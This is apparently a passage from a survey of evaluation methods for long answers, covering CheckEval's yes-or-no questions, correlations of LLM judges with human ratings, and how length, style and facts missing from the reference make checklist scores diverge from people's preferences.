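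People may care about truth even though factuality has a small weight. If most pairs contained two fairly accurate answers, factuality could seldom decide between them. Automatic tools measured all nine qualities, and errors in the factuality scores would also weaken their link with preference. The negative weight on relevance is more likely to reflect overlap between the measures than a liking for irrelevant answers, which is another reason not to read the weights too literally.

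CheckEval measures text quality with yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues wrote questions such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", used GPT-4o to add and filter more, and scored each text by its share of "yes" answers. They compared these scores with human ratings of news summaries and conversational replies. The baseline was G-Eval, in which a language model rates each quality on a scale.

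Splitting each judgement into small questions raised the average rank correlation with people's ratings for all 12 judges on summaries and for 10 of the 12 on conversations. The average gain was about 0.08 on summaries and 0.07 on conversations. For GPT-4o, the correlation on summaries rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but for GPT-4 Turbo it rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Agreement among the judges improved far more, by 0.45 on average.

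Few of these questions concerned facts, so the result supports the yes-or-no format more than it supports fact lists. *Ask, Don’t Judge*, which describes a similar method, reports especially strong results on tests of whether a summary is factually consistent with its source.

### Length, style and facts outside the reference

Length explains some of the mismatch between scores and people's judgements. On AlignBench's factual questions, the answers that people ranked first were on average 85% longer than those they ranked last, compared with only 20% longer in MinosEval's rankings. People may have liked detail for its own sake, or the longer answers may have contained useful facts that the reference lacked. Fan, Wang and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

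People seem to reward length less when they compare answers with a reference. In LFQA-E, length alone predicted their choices poorly, especially in English. Part of its low accuracy comes from ties, however, which length can rarely predict because two answers seldom have exactly the same length.

A language model that judges whole answers can favour longer answers more than people do. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs of answers, choosing the longer answer in 248 and the shorter in 171. If these disagreements would otherwise have split evenly, the preference for length accounts for the difference of 77, or about 18% of them, and the rest must have other causes.

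Style is a second cause of disagreement between checklist scores and human judgements. Shuffling the sentences of a good answer about the Titanic would leave its facts unchanged, so it could keep its full score, but few readers would prefer the shuffled version. Coherence had the largest weight in the predictions by Jahan and colleagues, and a fact list doesn't measure it. This limits how closely the scores can follow general preference, though it isn't a defect in a test of accuracy and completeness.

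Checklist scores can be higher or lower than human judgements when answers include claims that aren't in the reference. A reader may give an answer about the Titanic credit for accurately describing the Carpathia's rescue of survivors, or mark it down for inventing a second iceberg. Neither would change the score if the checklist covers only the collision, the deaths and the lifeboats. On AlignBench, the models' answers were on average longer than the references, so they could include plenty of unlisted material, both true and false.

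A checklist ignores statements outside the reference, whether they are correct or false. The labels in LFQA-E can't show how much this matters, because the annotators also judged answers by their overlap with the reference. For MinosEval, people ranked whole answers and could look up the claims in them, so those rankings could show the effect. Fan, Wang and colleagues sorted 200 of their method's errors into five types, including badly extracted key facts and wrong entailment judgements, but none of the types covers statements outside the reference.
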